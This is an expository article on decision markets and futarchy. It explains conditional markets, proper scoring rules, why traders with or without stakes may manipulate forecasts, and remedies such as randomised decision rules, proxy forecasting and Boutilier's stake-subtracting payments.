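# Decision markets and futarchy when traders have stakes in the chosen action

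## How a market can choose an action, and what it means to have a stake in the choice

A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each possible action, whose prices inform or determine the choice. A company deciding whether to replace its chief executive could let people trade its shares in two markets, one conditional on the executive leaving and the other on the executive staying, and then choose the option with the higher price. Futarchy is the proposal to run a government this way.

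Robin Hanson, then a graduate student at Caltech and now an economist at George Mason University, proposed the idea on 25 April 1996 in a short web page called *Policy Markets*. His example was that year's American presidential election. One market takes bets on whether the country will go to war and cancels them if Bill Clinton loses. A second market takes the same bets but cancels them if Clinton wins. The difference between the two prices estimates whether re-electing Clinton makes war more or less likely. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson described this as a simple combination of two old thoughts, that speculative markets are good at gathering information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. He added that organisations have begun to try the idea only in the last few years.

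Hanson's manifesto *Futarchy* (2000) extended decision markets to whole governments, under the slogan "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives would define a number that stands for national welfare and oversee its measurement. Anyone could then bet on what that number would be with and without a proposed policy. The policy would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise the number.

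Decision markets appealed partly as a way to avoid relying on advice from people with a stake in the decision. Hanson wrote in 1996 that listeners reasonably suspect pundits of bias, whereas a market could supply "neutral expert estimates". The manifesto adds that a country cannot just hand power to its experts, because they might then act in their own interest. But whoever moves the price in a decision market also influences the decision, and people who badly want a particular decision are as free to trade as anyone else. Whether the market filters out such interests or gives them a new way to influence the decision depends on the details of how it works.

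### Trades that count only if the plan goes ahead

Suppose a firm is considering building a second factory. Its board opens two markets in the firm's shares. Trades in the first count only if the board approves the factory, and trades in the second count only if the board rejects it. The board announces that it will choose the option whose market has the higher price.

Anna expects the factory to do well. In the adoption market she agrees to buy 100 shares from Ben at 52 each. In the rejection market Carl agrees to buy 100 shares from Dora at 50 each. The exchange holds everyone's money and shares in the meantime. On the closing day the prices still stand at 52 and 50, so the board adopts the plan. The exchange cancels the trade between Carl and Dora and returns his 5,000 and her shares, so neither gains or loses anything. Anna's trade goes through. If the shares later stand at 55 she has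 made 300, and if they stand at 49 she has lost 300.

Nobody ever learns what the shares would have been worth without the factory. The price of 50 helped decide whether to build it, but nobody can check whether that price was right, and those who traded at it face no penalty if they were wrong.

Conditional tickets give the same result without cancelling anything. A bank can take one dollar and issue two tickets, "one dollar if the board adopts" and "one dollar if the board rejects", at no risk, since exactly one will pay. The bank can split a share into two tickets the same way. Traders then buy adoption share tickets with adoption dollar tickets. If the board rejects the plan, the tickets on both sides of these trades become worthless, but each trader still has the rejection tickets from the original split.

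The board also has to say what "higher" means, because a price can jump for a minute. Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, imagines a company, OldTek, whose charter obliges the board to dismiss the chief executive on a clear signal from two such markets. The signal might count as clear if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers in the dismissal market offer more than sellers in the other market ask. *An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014), an essay by a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought futarchy to people designing organisations run by software. It has the markets run for about two weeks and compares average prices. Averaging gives other traders time to notice a strange price and trade against it.

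### Why a price can stand for an expectation

Anna does not know what the shares will be worth if the board adopts the plan. She can imagine many futures in which it does, some good for the firm and some bad, and average the share's value over them. Call that average E[V | adopt], the expected value of a share given adoption. If she buys at a price p, her expected profit per share is

Pr(adopt) × (E[V | adopt] − p).

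The probability of adoption affects the size of the expected profit but not its sign. So even a trader who thinks the plan will probably be rejected should buy whenever p is below her estimate and sell whenever p is above it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until nobody with money to spare sees a reason to continue, so the final price is a rough consensus about E[V | adopt]. By the same reasoning, 50 is an estimate of E[V | reject]. On this reading, traders collectively expect shareholders to be better off by 2 a share with the factory.

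Hanson notes in a footnote that this reading ignores differences in what money is worth to traders in different futures. Someone who will lose a job if the factory fails may gladly overpay for a bet that pays out in that event, as people overpay for insurance. A larger problem is that Anna's calculation treats the probability of adoption as given, although in a decision market her own trade can change it.

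The gap between the two prices is also harder for traders to correct than either price alone. Buterin gives the example of an analyst who expects a company's shares to stand at $7.20 if the chief executive stays, give or take $2.50, and thinks the executive accounts for about 8 cents of that. The markets show $7.70 if the executive stays and $7.40 if not, a gap of 30 cents. The analyst is fairly confident that this gap is too wide. But if the analyst sells in one market and buys in the other, the exchange will cancel one of the trades. The other is then a plain bet on the company, exposed to swings of $2.50 in order to profit from an error of 22 cents. Buterin concludes that futarchy suits large decisions better than small ones. Where the true gap is small, a wrong gap may also persist for some time.

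### Paying for forecasts directly

A market needs people on both sides of a trade, but many questions that matter to a firm are of interest to only a handful of employees. The sponsor can instead pay for forecasts using a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the forecast and the outcome. Much of the theory of decision markets uses scoring rules, partly because they make a trader's incentives easy to calculate.

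The oldest common one is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r that a project will finish on time. Write o = 1 if it does and o = 0 if it does not, and let the payment be 1 − (o − r)². Now suppose the forecaster's real belief is q. The expected payment is

1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain the project is, which the forecaster cannot change. The last term, (r − q)², is how much the forecaster lowers their expected score by reporting r while believing q. It is zero only when r = q, so the forecaster's single best choice is to report q honestly. Theorists call a rule with this property strictly proper. If a perfect score is worth $1,000, a forecaster who believes 70% expects $790 from reporting 70% and $750 from reporting 50%.

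When several people forecast the same thing, the sponsor would have to pay each of them and would still lack a single number to act on. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) solved both problems with the market scoring rule. Anyone may change the single current forecast at any time. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the previous one, and pays if the difference is negative. Nobody can alter the previous forecast, so subtracting its score doesn't change the incentive to be honest. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who believes q and moves the forecast from r₀ to r₁ expects to gain (r₀ − q)² − (r₁ − q)², the reduction in the forecast's squared distance from q.

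Suppose the forecast stands at 60% and a trader who believes the chance is 70% moves it there. With the same $1,000 scale, the trader wins $70 if the project finishes on time and loses $130 if it is late. If the trader is right about the 70%, the expected gain is $10. The sponsor's total payment stays small however many people take part, because the intermediate scores cancel and the sponsor pays only the last score minus the first. A quadratic market that opens at 50% costs the sponsor at most $250.

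All this assumes that traders are risk-neutral and that their well-being does not otherwise depend on the event. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, states that the rule draws out honest reports under these conditions. Assuming them is usually harmless for a weather forecast, but when the forecast is used to choose a factory site or a chief executive, some of the best-informed people will not meet them.

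### Four ways to gain

The simplest way to make money in a decision market is to trade on what you know. In Hanson's OldTek story, a junior employee called Disgruntled Jones believes the company would do better without its chief executive. With anonymity guaranteed, Jones buys shares in the dismissal market and profits if the board dismisses the executive and the company prospers. The sponsor wants Jones to trade this way, and the payment to Jones is the cost of learning what Jones knows.

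A trader can also gain by steering the decision towards the market where his or her own forecasts earn most. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire one of two software developers. Market prices imply a 60% chance of finishing on time for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70% and leaves B at 80%, the manager hires B. The market on A is then void, and the expert earns nothing on B because he or she did not change its price. If the expert instead trades last, raising A to 70% and pushing B down to 65%, the manager hires A. The expert now expects to earn the $10 from the quadratic example, and the false report about B costs nothing because the exchange cancels that market.

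The manager ended up with the developer less likely to finish, although the expert had no preference between the two. The report about B was manipulation, which means trading or reporting against one's own beliefs to change a price or a decision. The only motive was the payment scheme. Tuomas Sandholm and Abraham Othman proved that the problem is general when the decision maker always picks the action that looks best, and *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites their result as a reason it is hard to let such markets make real decisions.

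A stake is a gain or loss that the action itself brings to a trader, apart from any trading profit or score. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave stakes out of their model. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies them and reports finding no earlier work on experts who care what the decision maker chooses.

In the factory example, if informed traders would value the shares at 49 with the factory and 50 without it, the board should reject the plan. But suppose a builder expects to make 400,000 on the construction contract. She buys 20,000 shares in the adoption market at an average of 50.5, which pushes the price to 52, and the board adopts the plan. She has overpaid by about 30,000 but is still 370,000 ahead. She could do this more cheaply by instead selling in the rejection market until the price there falls to 48. If the board then adopts the plan, the exchange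 cancels her sales and the manipulation costs her nothing. She loses money on those sales only if the board rejects the plan.

The usual reply, which Buterin attributes to Hanson and to the economist David Friedman, is that a wrong price lets other traders profit by correcting it. If the adoption price is 52 and the shares will be worth 49, others can make money by selling to the builder, and they will prevail as long as they have more to trade with than she does. This is persuasive for the adoption market, where the trades stand if she gets the plan adopted. It is weaker for the rejection market, where a trader who buys at 48 collects only if the board rejects the plan, which is unlikely until enough other people have bought as well.

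As early as 2002, in his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson asked whether interested parties could "buy" a favourable decision, and conceded that their gains from the decision might outweigh their trading losses. He then sketched a model in which prices reflect what the other traders can infer from the total of orders. If everyone knows how strongly a group wants to push the price, the others discount its orders and the push has no effect. Otherwise, the price becomes less accurate but has no net bias in either direction. The errors therefore tend to average out over many prices, but a single error can still lead a board to make the wrong decision about building one factory. For the same reason, Hanson would let OldTek's chief executive trade only under his own name and with his pay on public record, so that others can allow for his motives.

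Some stakes give a trader the same interests as the decision maker. A long-standing shareholder gains from the choice when it raises the share price, which is also what the board wants. The builder's stake does harm because she earns the same from building the factory whether it helps the firm or ruins it.

The remaining way to gain is to influence the outcome or its measurement. A manager could sell adoption shares at 52 and then let the new factory run badly. An official who certifies whether developer A has finished on time could raise the forecast for A from 60% to 99%, wait for the manager to hire A, and sign the certificate on the due date, whatever state the software is in. That would earn the official about $160 on the quadratic scale. Buterin describes a political version, in which an interest group that cannot win support for a harmful policy lobbies to add something to the welfare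 measure that the policy is sure to raise. The traders may then forecast the measure honestly and correctly, and the policy will pass. A scoring rule cannot detect the problem, because it compares the forecast with the recorded outcome, and here the two agree.

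## Othman and Sandholm's theorem: why even a trader with no stake may mislead the decision maker

The expert in the hiring example lied about developer B without caring which developer got the job. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm asked whether a better payment formula could prevent this. Their paper *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) begins with a decision maker who consults a single expert. The expert forecasts each action's chance of success, the decision maker uses a decision rule to choose an action from the forecasts, and a scoring rule determines the expert's pay. They focus mainly on the max rule, which takes the action with the best forecast. It is deterministic, meaning that the same forecasts always lead to the same action. Their first theorem is that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper scoring rule, which is one that always makes a fully honest report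 the expert's single best choice.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

A short counting argument proves the theorem. Suppose a manager uses a deterministic rule to choose between developers A and B, and some scoring rule is strictly proper for that rule. Combining three different forecasts for A with three for B gives nine possible reports. Each report leads to one hire, so at least five of the nine lead to the same hire, say A. Those five contain at most three different forecasts for A, so two of them, P and P′, must have the same forecast for A but different forecasts for B. For example, both might give A a 70% chance of finishing on time, while P gives B 40% and P′ gives B 50%.

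Suppose one expert believes P and another believes P′. The manager hires A whichever of these an expert reports, and both experts think A has a 70% chance. They therefore agree on the expected score of reporting P, and on that of reporting P′. But a strictly proper scoring rule must make the first expert expect more from P and the second expect more from P′, so no such rule exists. The argument holds even if the payment depends on everything in the report, including the forecast for B. A larger grid of reports proves the same for any number of actions.

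This result alone is not very alarming. An expert who gains nothing by lying about B may as well be honest, and a wrong forecast for B does no harm if A really is the better developer. Lying becomes a problem when the expert can earn more by getting the manager to choose the worse developer.

### Steering towards a predictable failure

Othman and Sandholm's example has two actions, with success chances of 0.5 and 0.25. The expert receives one plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to whatever then happens. This is a standard strictly proper rule for events that the forecast cannot influence. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the expert's expected score is

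1 + log₁₀ 0.5 ≈ 0.70.

If the expert instead reports 0.1 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score is

1 + 0.25 log₁₀ 0.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The expert earns about 8% more by halving the chance of success. Paying experts for accuracy gives them a reason to prefer predictable actions, including those that will almost certainly fail.

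Every symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, has this fault under the max rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest expert when the chosen action succeeds with probability p. Symmetry means that G(p) = G(1 − p). Strict properness makes G strictly convex, so that its graph lies below any straight line joining two of its points. Since ½ is the midpoint between p and 1 − p,

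G(½) < ½G(p) + ½G(1 − p) = G(p).

An expert therefore earns the least from an action with even odds, and earns more as the odds move away from even in either direction. The problem can arise even when the best action's chance of success is not exactly 50%. Under the quadratic rule on the $1,000 scale, an honest expert expects to earn $760 from an action with a 60% chance of success and $910 from one with a 10% chance.

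### Charging the expert for failure

Othman and Sandholm's solution for a single expert is an asymmetric rule. If the expert forecasts p for the chosen action, the payment is 1 − (1 − p)² when it succeeds and −p² when it fails. An expert who believes q but reports r for that action expects

q[1 − (1 − r)²] − (1 − q)r² = q² − (r − q)².

The best report is r = q, which gives an expected score of q². This score rises with q, so the expert now wants the decision maker to take the action most likely to succeed. In the example, the expert's expected score is 0.25 if the decision maker takes the better action and 0.0625 if they take the worse one. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended this kind of rule to a wide class of decision rules. The incentives are "quasi-strictly proper", meaning that an expert does best only by being honest about the actions the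 decision maker might take, but can misreport the others without lowering their expected score as long as the decision stays the same.

The asymmetric rule, which is the quadratic rule with a fixed charge of 1 for failure, can also be read as a bonus of 1 for success minus the forecast's squared error. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) develops this second reading. It distinguishes a forecast's correctness for actions that might be taken from its correctness for actions that will not be, and proves that classical scoring rules generally fail when forecasts influence what happens. In decision problems, however, a sponsor can start with a payment that tracks the decision maker's utility and add a suitably scaled strictly proper score. The scale matters because if the bonus for success stays at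 1 but the charge for squared error doubles, an honest expert expects q − 2q(1 − q). This is −0.125 for an action with a 25% chance of success and −0.08 for one with a 10% chance, so the expert would again prefer the worse action.

A decision maker with only one adviser may not need forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. It can offer an expert a percentage of the eventual profit and ask which investment to make. More generally, they show that a scoring rule can draw out the decision maker's preferred action whenever a convex function of the outcome probabilities represents their preferences. This covers anyone who maximises expected value, but not someone who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either. Dividing the credit among several advisers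 who disagree remains an open problem, which matters for markets because their main purpose is to combine many people's knowledge.

### Why the charge disappears in a market

A market scoring rule pays a trader the new forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score. The asymmetric rule's fixed charge for failure is in both scores, so it cancels. A sponsor who uses the asymmetric rule in a market therefore pays traders exactly what the ordinary quadratic rule would, and the rule no longer gives them an incentive to prefer success.

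That doesn't change the hiring example. The expert can still earn an expected $10 by correcting A to 70% and falsely lowering B from 80% to 65%, which reduces the manager's chance of finishing on time by ten percentage points. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule removes such incentives from a market that uses the max rule.

A trader who discovers that the favourite is a bad choice can profit from that knowledge only if the decision maker still chooses it. In the 2014 paper's energy example, market prices imply a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, which voids the solar market and leaves the expert unpaid. If the expert reports solar's chance honestly but claims that wind has none, the company invests in solar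 and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under Chen and colleagues' version of the quadratic rule.

Later traders can undo some of these lies at a profit. In the hiring example, a trader who shares the expert's true beliefs could raise B from 65% back to 80%. The manager would then hire B, and that trader would expect to earn $22.50, all of it at the expert's expense. Lowering the estimate for the better developer is therefore risky unless the expert trades last.

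Talking up the worse action is safer, because the manipulator merely earns nothing if someone corrects the price. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which prices stand at 0.8 for one action and 0.3 for another, and a trader believes the correct values are 0.8 and 0.75. An honest report earns nothing, because the decision maker takes the first action, whose price is already right. If the trader instead raises the second price to 0.81, the decision maker takes the second action, and the trader's expected gain is 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20. (Chen and Kash give it as about 0.15, which does not match their formula.) Anyone who then lowers 0.81 to the correct 0.75 switches the decision back to the first action and earns nothing for the correction. The usual defence against manipulation, that others can profit by correcting a wrong price, therefore fails here.

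Chen and Kash looked for partial remedies. Traders have a good reason to be honest, even under an ordinary scoring rule, if they are confident that the final prices will be right regardless of their own trades. A sponsor could also pick a trader at random, perhaps once a day, and pay that trader the full score of his or her forecast instead of the difference between that score and the previous forecast's. The chosen trader would then face the same incentives as a single expert and would be willing to correct a price that had got stuck. Each such offer increases the sponsor's possible losses.

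### Giving every action a chance

The problem arises because some actions are not taken, but Chen and Kash showed that choosing at random, with better forecasts making an action more likely, does not solve it. They paired this kind of decision rule with a scoring rule that is strictly proper for a single expert. Suppose that two actions have correct prices of 0.8 and 0.7, and that the decision maker chooses each with probability proportional to its price. In a market, a trader who agrees with both prices still does best to change them to 0.75 and 0.75, which lowers the chance of success from 0.753 to 0.75. The trader's own expected score falls by 0.005, but the expected score of the previous forecast, which the trader has to pay, falls by 0.01, so the trader makes a small expected profit by removing information that the decision maker needed.

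Later in 2011, Chen and colleagues found a payment that works. If the decision maker takes action a with probability d(a), each trader's ordinary score for that action is divided by d(a). A trader's expected payment is then

Σ d(a) × [expected score for a] ÷ d(a) = Σ [expected score for a],

where the sum runs over all actions. The probabilities cancel. A trader expects exactly what he or she would earn from a separate prediction market on each action if every action could be tried. Honesty maximises each term, and influencing the decision brings no extra profit.

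Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. An expert who raises A's forecast from 60% to 70% and leaves B's unchanged will probably see the manager hire B. But in the 5% of cases where A gets the job, the manager pays twenty times the usual amount, so the expected gain is still $10. If the expert also falsely lowers B's forecast to 65%, A becomes the likely hire. The expected gain on A remains $10, but the false report on B now has an expected cost of $22.50, because B still has a 5% chance of being hired and the penalty is twenty times as large. Overall, the expert expects to lose $12.50 by lying instead of gaining $10.

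The payment works only if the decision rule has full support, meaning it gives every action some chance of being taken. The calculation above proves that full support is sufficient, since any ordinary strictly proper score can then be divided by the probabilities. Full support is also necessary. Suppose some final set of prices gives action k no chance, and two traders have beliefs that differ only about k. At those final prices, k will not happen, so any given report has the same expected score for both traders. The same report is therefore best for both, but it cannot be the honest report of each, so at least one trader has no strict incentive to be honest.

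There is a technical exception when there is only one expert, because that expert's report alone determines the probabilities. The exception has little practical value, because Chen and colleagues proved that even if a strictly proper scheme rules out an action after one report, there are reports arbitrarily close to it after which every action could be chosen.

They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions are likely to be marked, they neglect the others. If every question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to the ones less likely to be picked, the expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything. Traders, like students, do not need to know the exact probabilities. They only need to trust the decision maker to give every action a chance and to scale the payments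 accordingly. The decision maker can choose the probabilities after seeing the final prices.

The guarantee applies to each report on its own. A trader who plans to trade several times may still mislead others early and profit from correcting them later, as in ordinary prediction markets. When information about one action is irrelevant to the others, the known results on prediction markets apply, and prices eventually reflect what traders know. The 2014 paper leaves open whether this also holds when the same information is relevant to several actions.

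### What the lottery costs

One drawback of getting honest forecasts this way is that the manager sometimes hires the wrong person. A 5% chance of hiring someone ten percentage points less likely to finish on time lowers the overall chance of finishing on time by only half a point. That may be worthwhile for good forecasts about software developers, but few boards would accept a 5% chance of appointing a chief executive they expect to ruin the company.

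The payments get larger as the worse action becomes less likely. If A has a 5% chance of being hired, an expert who corrects A's forecast could win $1,400 or lose $2,600, instead of $70 or $130. At 1%, the amounts are $7,000 and $13,000. The expected gain is $10 in each case, but only a trader indifferent to risk would find all three bets equally attractive.

The sponsor's possible losses grow in the same way. Suppose traders push A's forecast from 50% to zero, the lottery still selects A despite its 5% chance, and A finishes late. The manager then owes traders $5,000 for predicting the delay, instead of the usual $250. If A's chance of selection were 1%, the manager would owe $25,000. If a decision rule lets an action's chance of selection come arbitrarily close to zero, the sponsor's worst-case loss has no limit.

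Chen and colleagues start from the sponsor's budget instead. For each action, the sponsor works out the most that the ordinary market could owe given its opening and final prices, and divides this by the budget to get the smallest probability it can give that action without risking owing more than the budget. The best action gets the remaining probability. If both markets opened at 50% and closed at 70% for A and 80% for B, they could owe at most $160 and $210. With a budget of $1,000, the sponsor must give A at least 16%, so B gets 84%. With $10,000, A needs only 1.6%. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 100%, the budget is too small for any rule to work.

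Money does not make the manager's commitment to the lottery credible. Once the lottery has picked A, the manager already has the forecasts and would prefer to ignore the result and hire B. Traders who expect this will assume A has no chance of being hired, so they lose their incentive to be honest about A. Chen and colleagues concede that asking a manager to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior" and say that practical decision markets probably need a more credible design.

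### Shares instead of scores

People used to trading shares may find it strange to submit probabilities and receive scores. Under a scoring rule, traders also owe money when their forecasts turn out badly, and dividing by small probabilities can make those debts very large. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version where an automated market maker sells shares. A share in "A finishes on time" pays 1/d(A) dollars if the manager hires A and A is on time, and nothing otherwise. If A has a 5% chance of being hired and a 70% chance of finishing on time, the share pays $20 with probability 3.5% and is worth 70 cents on average. Unlike the conditional trades described earlier, purchases are not refunded when the manager chooses someone else.

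A trader who moves a price by buying shares expects the same profit as under the scoring rule, but the sponsor bears more of the risk. Wang and Pfeiffer give an example with two actions whose prices both start at 50%. A trader moves one to 88% by buying two shares and the other to 27% by buying one share in failure. The purchases cost $2.05 in total, which is the most the trader can lose. If the first action has a 5% chance of being taken, the same forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule could cost the trader $28.70. The sponsor's worst loss rises from $11.30 under the scoring rule to $37.90 with shares. The sponsor also can't set aside enough money in advance, because nobody knows how many shares traders will buy.

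Short selling can shift some or all of this risk back to traders. Wang and Pfeiffer also suggest using outside insurers. A bundle of one share in each possible outcome for A costs $1 and pays 1/d(A) if the manager hires A, however the project turns out. An insurer who sells these bundles to the market maker is betting only on the lottery, at fair odds, and needs no opinion about the developers. The sponsor could then use smaller probabilities for bad actions and still know its own worst-case loss. The insurer would have to make the rare but enormous payouts, and would presumably want a fee.

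### Forecasting something other than the outcome

The theorem concerns payments that depend on what happens after the chosen action. Wang and Pfeiffer's *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids it by paying for forecasts of something the manager can check whatever the decision. Suppose the manager has a private impression of A, perhaps from a trial task. Traders forecast whether that impression is favourable. The manager pays them according to the impression, then uses it and their forecasts to choose the better developer every time. The choice does not affect the traders' scores, so they cannot increase their payments by influencing it.

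This works because good developers tend to impress both the manager and the traders, but the link is weaker than a direct forecast would be. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations each private signal is right two times in three. Starting from even odds, a trader with a favourable signal about A should believe that A will succeed with probability 2/3. The chance that the manager's signal is also favourable is only

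2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

Under a quadratic scoring rule, moving a forecast from 1/2 to 5/9 has an expected reward of about $3, compared with $28 for moving it to 2/3. The sponsor would have to raise the stakes ninefold to give the same reward for the same knowledge. That cost is fixed, whereas the cost of dividing by a probability grows without limit as the probability shrinks.

A manager with no private signal has two other options. The manager can give one expert a share of the profits to act as an adviser, and have the other experts forecast what the adviser saw. Or the manager can pay two experts for reporting matching signals, and use earlier tasks to calculate a penalty for those who would agree whatever they saw. In both cases, the people who supply the signal must not collude with the people who forecast it.

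In the simulations, three learning agents and a learning decision maker repeatedly chose between two actions. After about 5 million rounds, their decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that could see every signal. The same researchers, Wang and Pfeiffer, had earlier trained simulated agents with the randomised kind of decision market in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). Neither experiment shows how people would trade. The proxy design also assumes that everyone's signals are independent and of the same kind. Knowing that A is about to resign, for example, would not help a trader predict how A did on last month's trial task, so the trader could not earn anything by revealing the resignation.

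All of these designs assume that people care only about what the sponsor pays them. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) place Othman and Sandholm's theorem in a wider family of results about forecasts that influence decisions. They note that the randomised remedy is unavailable when the forecaster gains from the action itself. The remedy requires the sponsor to divide the forecaster's score by a probability, and the sponsor cannot adjust outside gains in this way, such as a builder's profit from a new factory.

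## Paying an expert who gains from the decision

A sponsor who knows how much a builder would profit from a decision can subtract that amount from what the builder earns by forecasting, even though the sponsor cannot divide the profit by a probability. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist then at the University of Toronto, worked out this idea in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In his example, a mayor will hold a civic ceremony either in the town park or in a private banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and rents the hall if the chance passes some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it.

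The mayor has an easier task than the manager who had to hire a developer. She will find out whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony, so she can always score the forecast. The forecaster's only reason to lie is the kickback.

### What a $40 kickback does to a forecast

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 50% or more. She pays the forecaster by the quadratic rule, with $1,000 for a perfect score, and the kickback is $40, or 0.04 of a perfect score. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is q, somewhere below 0.5, can get the hall rented by reporting exactly 0.5. This lowers his expected score by (0.5 − q)², so lying pays when

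(0.5 − q)² < 0.04, which means q > 0.3.

He therefore reports 50% whenever his belief is between 30% and 50%. If he believes 40%, for example, he earns an expected $760 by reporting 40%, but $750 plus the kickback by reporting 50%.

The forecaster's lie can cost the town much more than he gains from it. Suppose the hall costs $500 and a rained-off ceremony would cost the town $1,000, so the mayor's threshold is 50%. If the chance of rain is 31%, using the park has an expected cost of $310. The lie raises the town's expected cost by $190, and the forecaster gains $3.90 after the loss on his score.

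The mayor can make lying more expensive by paying more for accuracy. The forecaster lies when his probability falls within a band whose width is the square root of the ratio of the kickback to the payment for a perfect score. If a perfect score pays $4,000, the band runs from 40% to 50%. At $16,000 it starts at 45%, and at $100,000 it starts at 48%. Halving the band requires quadrupling the payment, and no finite payment eliminates it. The remaining lies do less damage, because they concern days when the two venues are almost equally good. If all beliefs are equally likely, quadrupling the payment cuts the town's average loss from $20 to $5, which is a poor return on several thousand dollars of extra pay. The mayor could recover most of that money by charging the forecaster a fixed fee, which would not affect his incentives, but an unlucky forecaster could then owe her money.

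If the mayor knows the size of the kickback, she could also announce a threshold of 70%. The forecaster would then report 70% whenever he believed the chance was between 50% and 70%, and tell the truth otherwise, so she would choose the right venue every time. But she wouldn't know whether a forecaster who reported 70% believed that or only 51%. With a kickback above $250, he could profit even from falsely reporting 100%. Boutilier prefers to avoid this approach because once the mayor adjusts for lies and the forecaster adjusts for her adjustments, she will usually remain unsure what he believes.

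### Subtracting the stake

Boutilier's own remedy is for the mayor to pay the forecaster the ordinary score and deduct $40 if she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so his net payoff is just his score.

In general, let S(r, x) be any proper scoring rule for a report r and an outcome x. Let d(r) be the decision that follows from the report, and b(d, x) the expert's private benefit from decision d when the outcome is x. The compensation rule is

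C(r, x) = S(r, x) − b(d(r), x).

The expert's total income is C + b, which equals S, so an honest report maximizes the expert's expected income. If S is strictly proper, only an honest report does. Boutilier also proved the converse, that every payment that makes honesty optimal has the form S − b. The expert chooses a report to maximize expected total income, so total income must be a proper scoring rule, and the payment is what remains after subtracting the private benefit. A sponsor who wants to guarantee honesty can choose which proper scoring rule to use but must subtract b.

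One choice of S pays the expert just enough to make up for a decision he dislikes. The mayor would pay the forecaster $40 if she uses the park and nothing if she rents the hall. Counting his gain from the hall rental, he then gets $40 either way, so he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to forecast carefully. Adding a small quadratic score would give him a reason to be careful.

An expert with a large stake may refuse these terms. The builder from the factory example earns 400,000 if the board approves the plan, so under the rule she would owe 400,000 for an approval, and she would rather not advise. Boutilier distinguishes two standards for getting experts to take part. Under the weaker one, an honest expert never expects to pay the sponsor. Under the stronger one, an expert never does better by staying silent, even if she thinks silence would bring about the decision she wants.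 To meet the stronger standard, the board would have to pay the builder about 400,000 for a rejection. That could be worthwhile if the factory would cost shareholders a million, but not if it would cost them 200,000. If the board made such payments regularly, people would also have a reason to acquire stakes.

Boutilier recommends consulting experts whose interests match the sponsor's, whose stakes are small compared with the decision, or whom the sponsor can oblige to answer. In the published version of *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Boutilier is optimistic that firms can find such people, because employees' interests are usually fairly close to the firm's and outside consultants rarely have much at stake in a particular decision. Consultants who hope to be hired to carry out their own recommendation are an exception.

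### What the mayor has to know

The mayor doesn't need to tell the forecaster her threshold. She can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct from his payment whatever he gains from her decision, as long as he can check afterwards what she decided. Keeping the threshold secret also helps a little if she pays only the ordinary score. Suppose he thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Within that range, raising his report by x adds 0.2x to his expected kickback and lowers his expected score by x², so he exaggerates by at most ten percentage points instead of twenty.

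The mayor needs to know what the forecaster gains from each decision, and asking him is unlikely to work. Boutilier mentions preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a sponsor who always takes the action that looks best cannot, in general, get experts to be honest about both their stakes and their forecasts. But sponsors often know roughly what those stakes are. In the 2012 version, a chief strategy officer asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product, and Boutilier writes that it would be "unheard of" for the officer not to know roughly what the division head stands to gain.

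Suppose the mayor knows that the kickback is between $20 and $60, and deducts $40. If the kickback is $60, the forecaster still gains $20 from the hall, so he overstates the chance of rain when he believes it is between about 36% and 50%. If the kickback is $20, the deduction is too large, so he prefers the park and reports just under 50% when he believes the chance is between 50% and about 64%.

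Boutilier's theorems put limits on such errors. If the sponsor knows every private benefit to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the sponsor always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Under the quadratic rule, a lie of size x lowers the expert's expected score by x², so in the second case no lie is larger than √δ. The sponsor's loss is at most the size of the lie multiplied by the rate at which one decision's advantage over the other changes with the forecast. For the mayor that rate is $10 per percentage point, so a $20 error about the kickback can cost the town at most about $141. To halve this limit, she has to learn the kickback four times as precisely.

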